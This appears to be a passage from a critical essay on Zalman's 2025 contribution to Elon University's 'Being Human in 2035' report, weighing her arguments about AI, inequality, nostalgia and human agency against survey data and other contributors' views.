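Questions about policy are also harder than those in most forecasting contests. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Officials need such forecasts whenever they choose between policies. These forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens, a difficulty strategic foresight has always had.

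### Being human in 2035

Zalman returned to machine intelligence in a short essay, *We Must Have the Courage to Establish Human Values in Code* (2025). By then she worked at Deloitte, and language models had made AI an everyday subject. She wrote the essay in January in answer to a question from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina about how AI would change the experience of being human over the next decade. The Center published it that April in *Being Human in 2035*.

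The Imagining the Digital Future Center sent an online questionnaire to more than 2,000 experts between 27 December 2024 and 1 February 2025. It took most of the names from its earlier studies and its own database, and let people share the link. In all, 301 people answered at least one part of the questionnaire, and 191 of them answered the essay question. The centre calls this a "nonscientific canvassing" because it did not choose the experts at random. Half of those who answered expected AI to change people for better and worse in about equal measure, while 23 per cent expected mostly worse and 16 per cent mostly better. These figures describe only the people who replied, and experts in general may think differently. The canvassing has no margin of error, unlike the university's later survey of 1,005 American adults, which has one of 3.5 points, as Elon University's *Poll* reports. These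 limits do not count against Zalman's essay, which has to be judged on its arguments.

She began by rejecting part of the question, writing that the gap in wealth and income is too wide for anyone to generalise about a common human experience of AI over the next ten years. People with money, health and education may avoid the worst of technological unemployment, surveillance and algorithmic bias. They may enjoy longer lives and more efficient days, and feel that technology is a force for good. For people who can't avoid those harms, or who lack even decent broadband, life may become slightly or substantially worse. Zalman called these claims generalisations, and added that a good education had not protected anyone from misinformation.

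The objection to the question is good, because an average can hide one group's large loss behind another's large gain. Her prediction about who loses is less certain. A cheap chatbot that explains a tenancy agreement is worth more to someone who can't afford a lawyer than to someone who already has one. AI has also narrowed gaps between workers in some jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped the least experienced customer-service agents most and the best ones very little. But that finding covers people who kept their jobs, and Zalman also worried about those who would lose theirs.

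Another contributor, Ray Schroeder, a retired associate vice chancellor at the University of Illinois Springfield, predicted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III* that people would consult AI on their decisions and become less selfish, because it would steer them towards whatever serves everyone's interests. He was in a small minority, as only 12 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm to empathy and moral judgement, while 45 per cent expected more harm. Schroeder also wrote about "we" throughout, as though everyone would have the same AI and use it in the same way. Zalman had rejected that assumption, and her view is more plausible, since a landlord and a tenant may both consult an AI about the rent, but each will probably ask it for help in winning.

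### Nostalgia and control

The most original part of Zalman's essay is about people who live at a distance from AI and may escape the strain of arranging their lives around what she called a "rigidly rule-bound machine". She compared this with industrialisation, which made farm workers keep fixed hours, repeat small tasks and accept new kinds of supervision. It also led to a romantic longing for country life. She expected the people who benefit from AI to romanticise those it has left behind as simpler and more human. This would let the beneficiaries enjoy their privileges while pretending to be critical. "Rule-bound" fits the software that sets a warehouse worker's pace much better than it fits a language model, which can give different answers to the same question.

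Zalman suggested that people be curious about this nostalgia and use it to find out what they think is essentially human. But nostalgia is a poor guide. Town-dwellers who longed for the countryside tended to leave out the hunger and the child labour. By her own account, the nostalgic people would be well-off, so the values they found would come from how they imagined the poor. She gave Congress better advice in 2007, when she spoke about listening to several groups of Afghans before deciding what they cared about.

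She wanted people to identify these values and then have the courage to establish them in code, ethical precepts, policy and regulation. She proposed no particular rules, and she did not say which values she meant, who should decide on them or who would enforce them. She also proposed no measures against the unemployment, surveillance and bias she had raised at the start, although some already existed. Since 2023, for example, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias.

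She gave more attention to whether people believe they can act. Zalman wrote that almost every day she heard people talk as if AI were coming for them and nothing could stop it. She thought this loss of belief was already one of AI's most harmful effects. She saw AI as a tool that people can direct, not a "tidal wave". In 2013 she had similarly accused Americans of telling themselves that technology has a power of its own. Both times she treated the stories people tell about technology as a cause of what happens. In this view, officials who think AI is inevitable will not try to regulate it, which helps make it inevitable.

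She is right that people decide what to build, but her argument, like Schroeder's, depends on who "we" are. A company that slows down may lose its customers to one that doesn't, so directing AI takes agreement between rivals as well as courage. Developers also cannot simply write values into code, because a language model gets most of its behaviour from training, which they control imperfectly. Thomas Gilbert, who runs the company Hortus AI and also contributed to the report, came closer to addressing these problems, complaining that the public does not get to decide what companies build and that training methods may favour whatever values are easiest to automate. The people Zalman expects AI to harm most have the least say over what companies build and how they train it.
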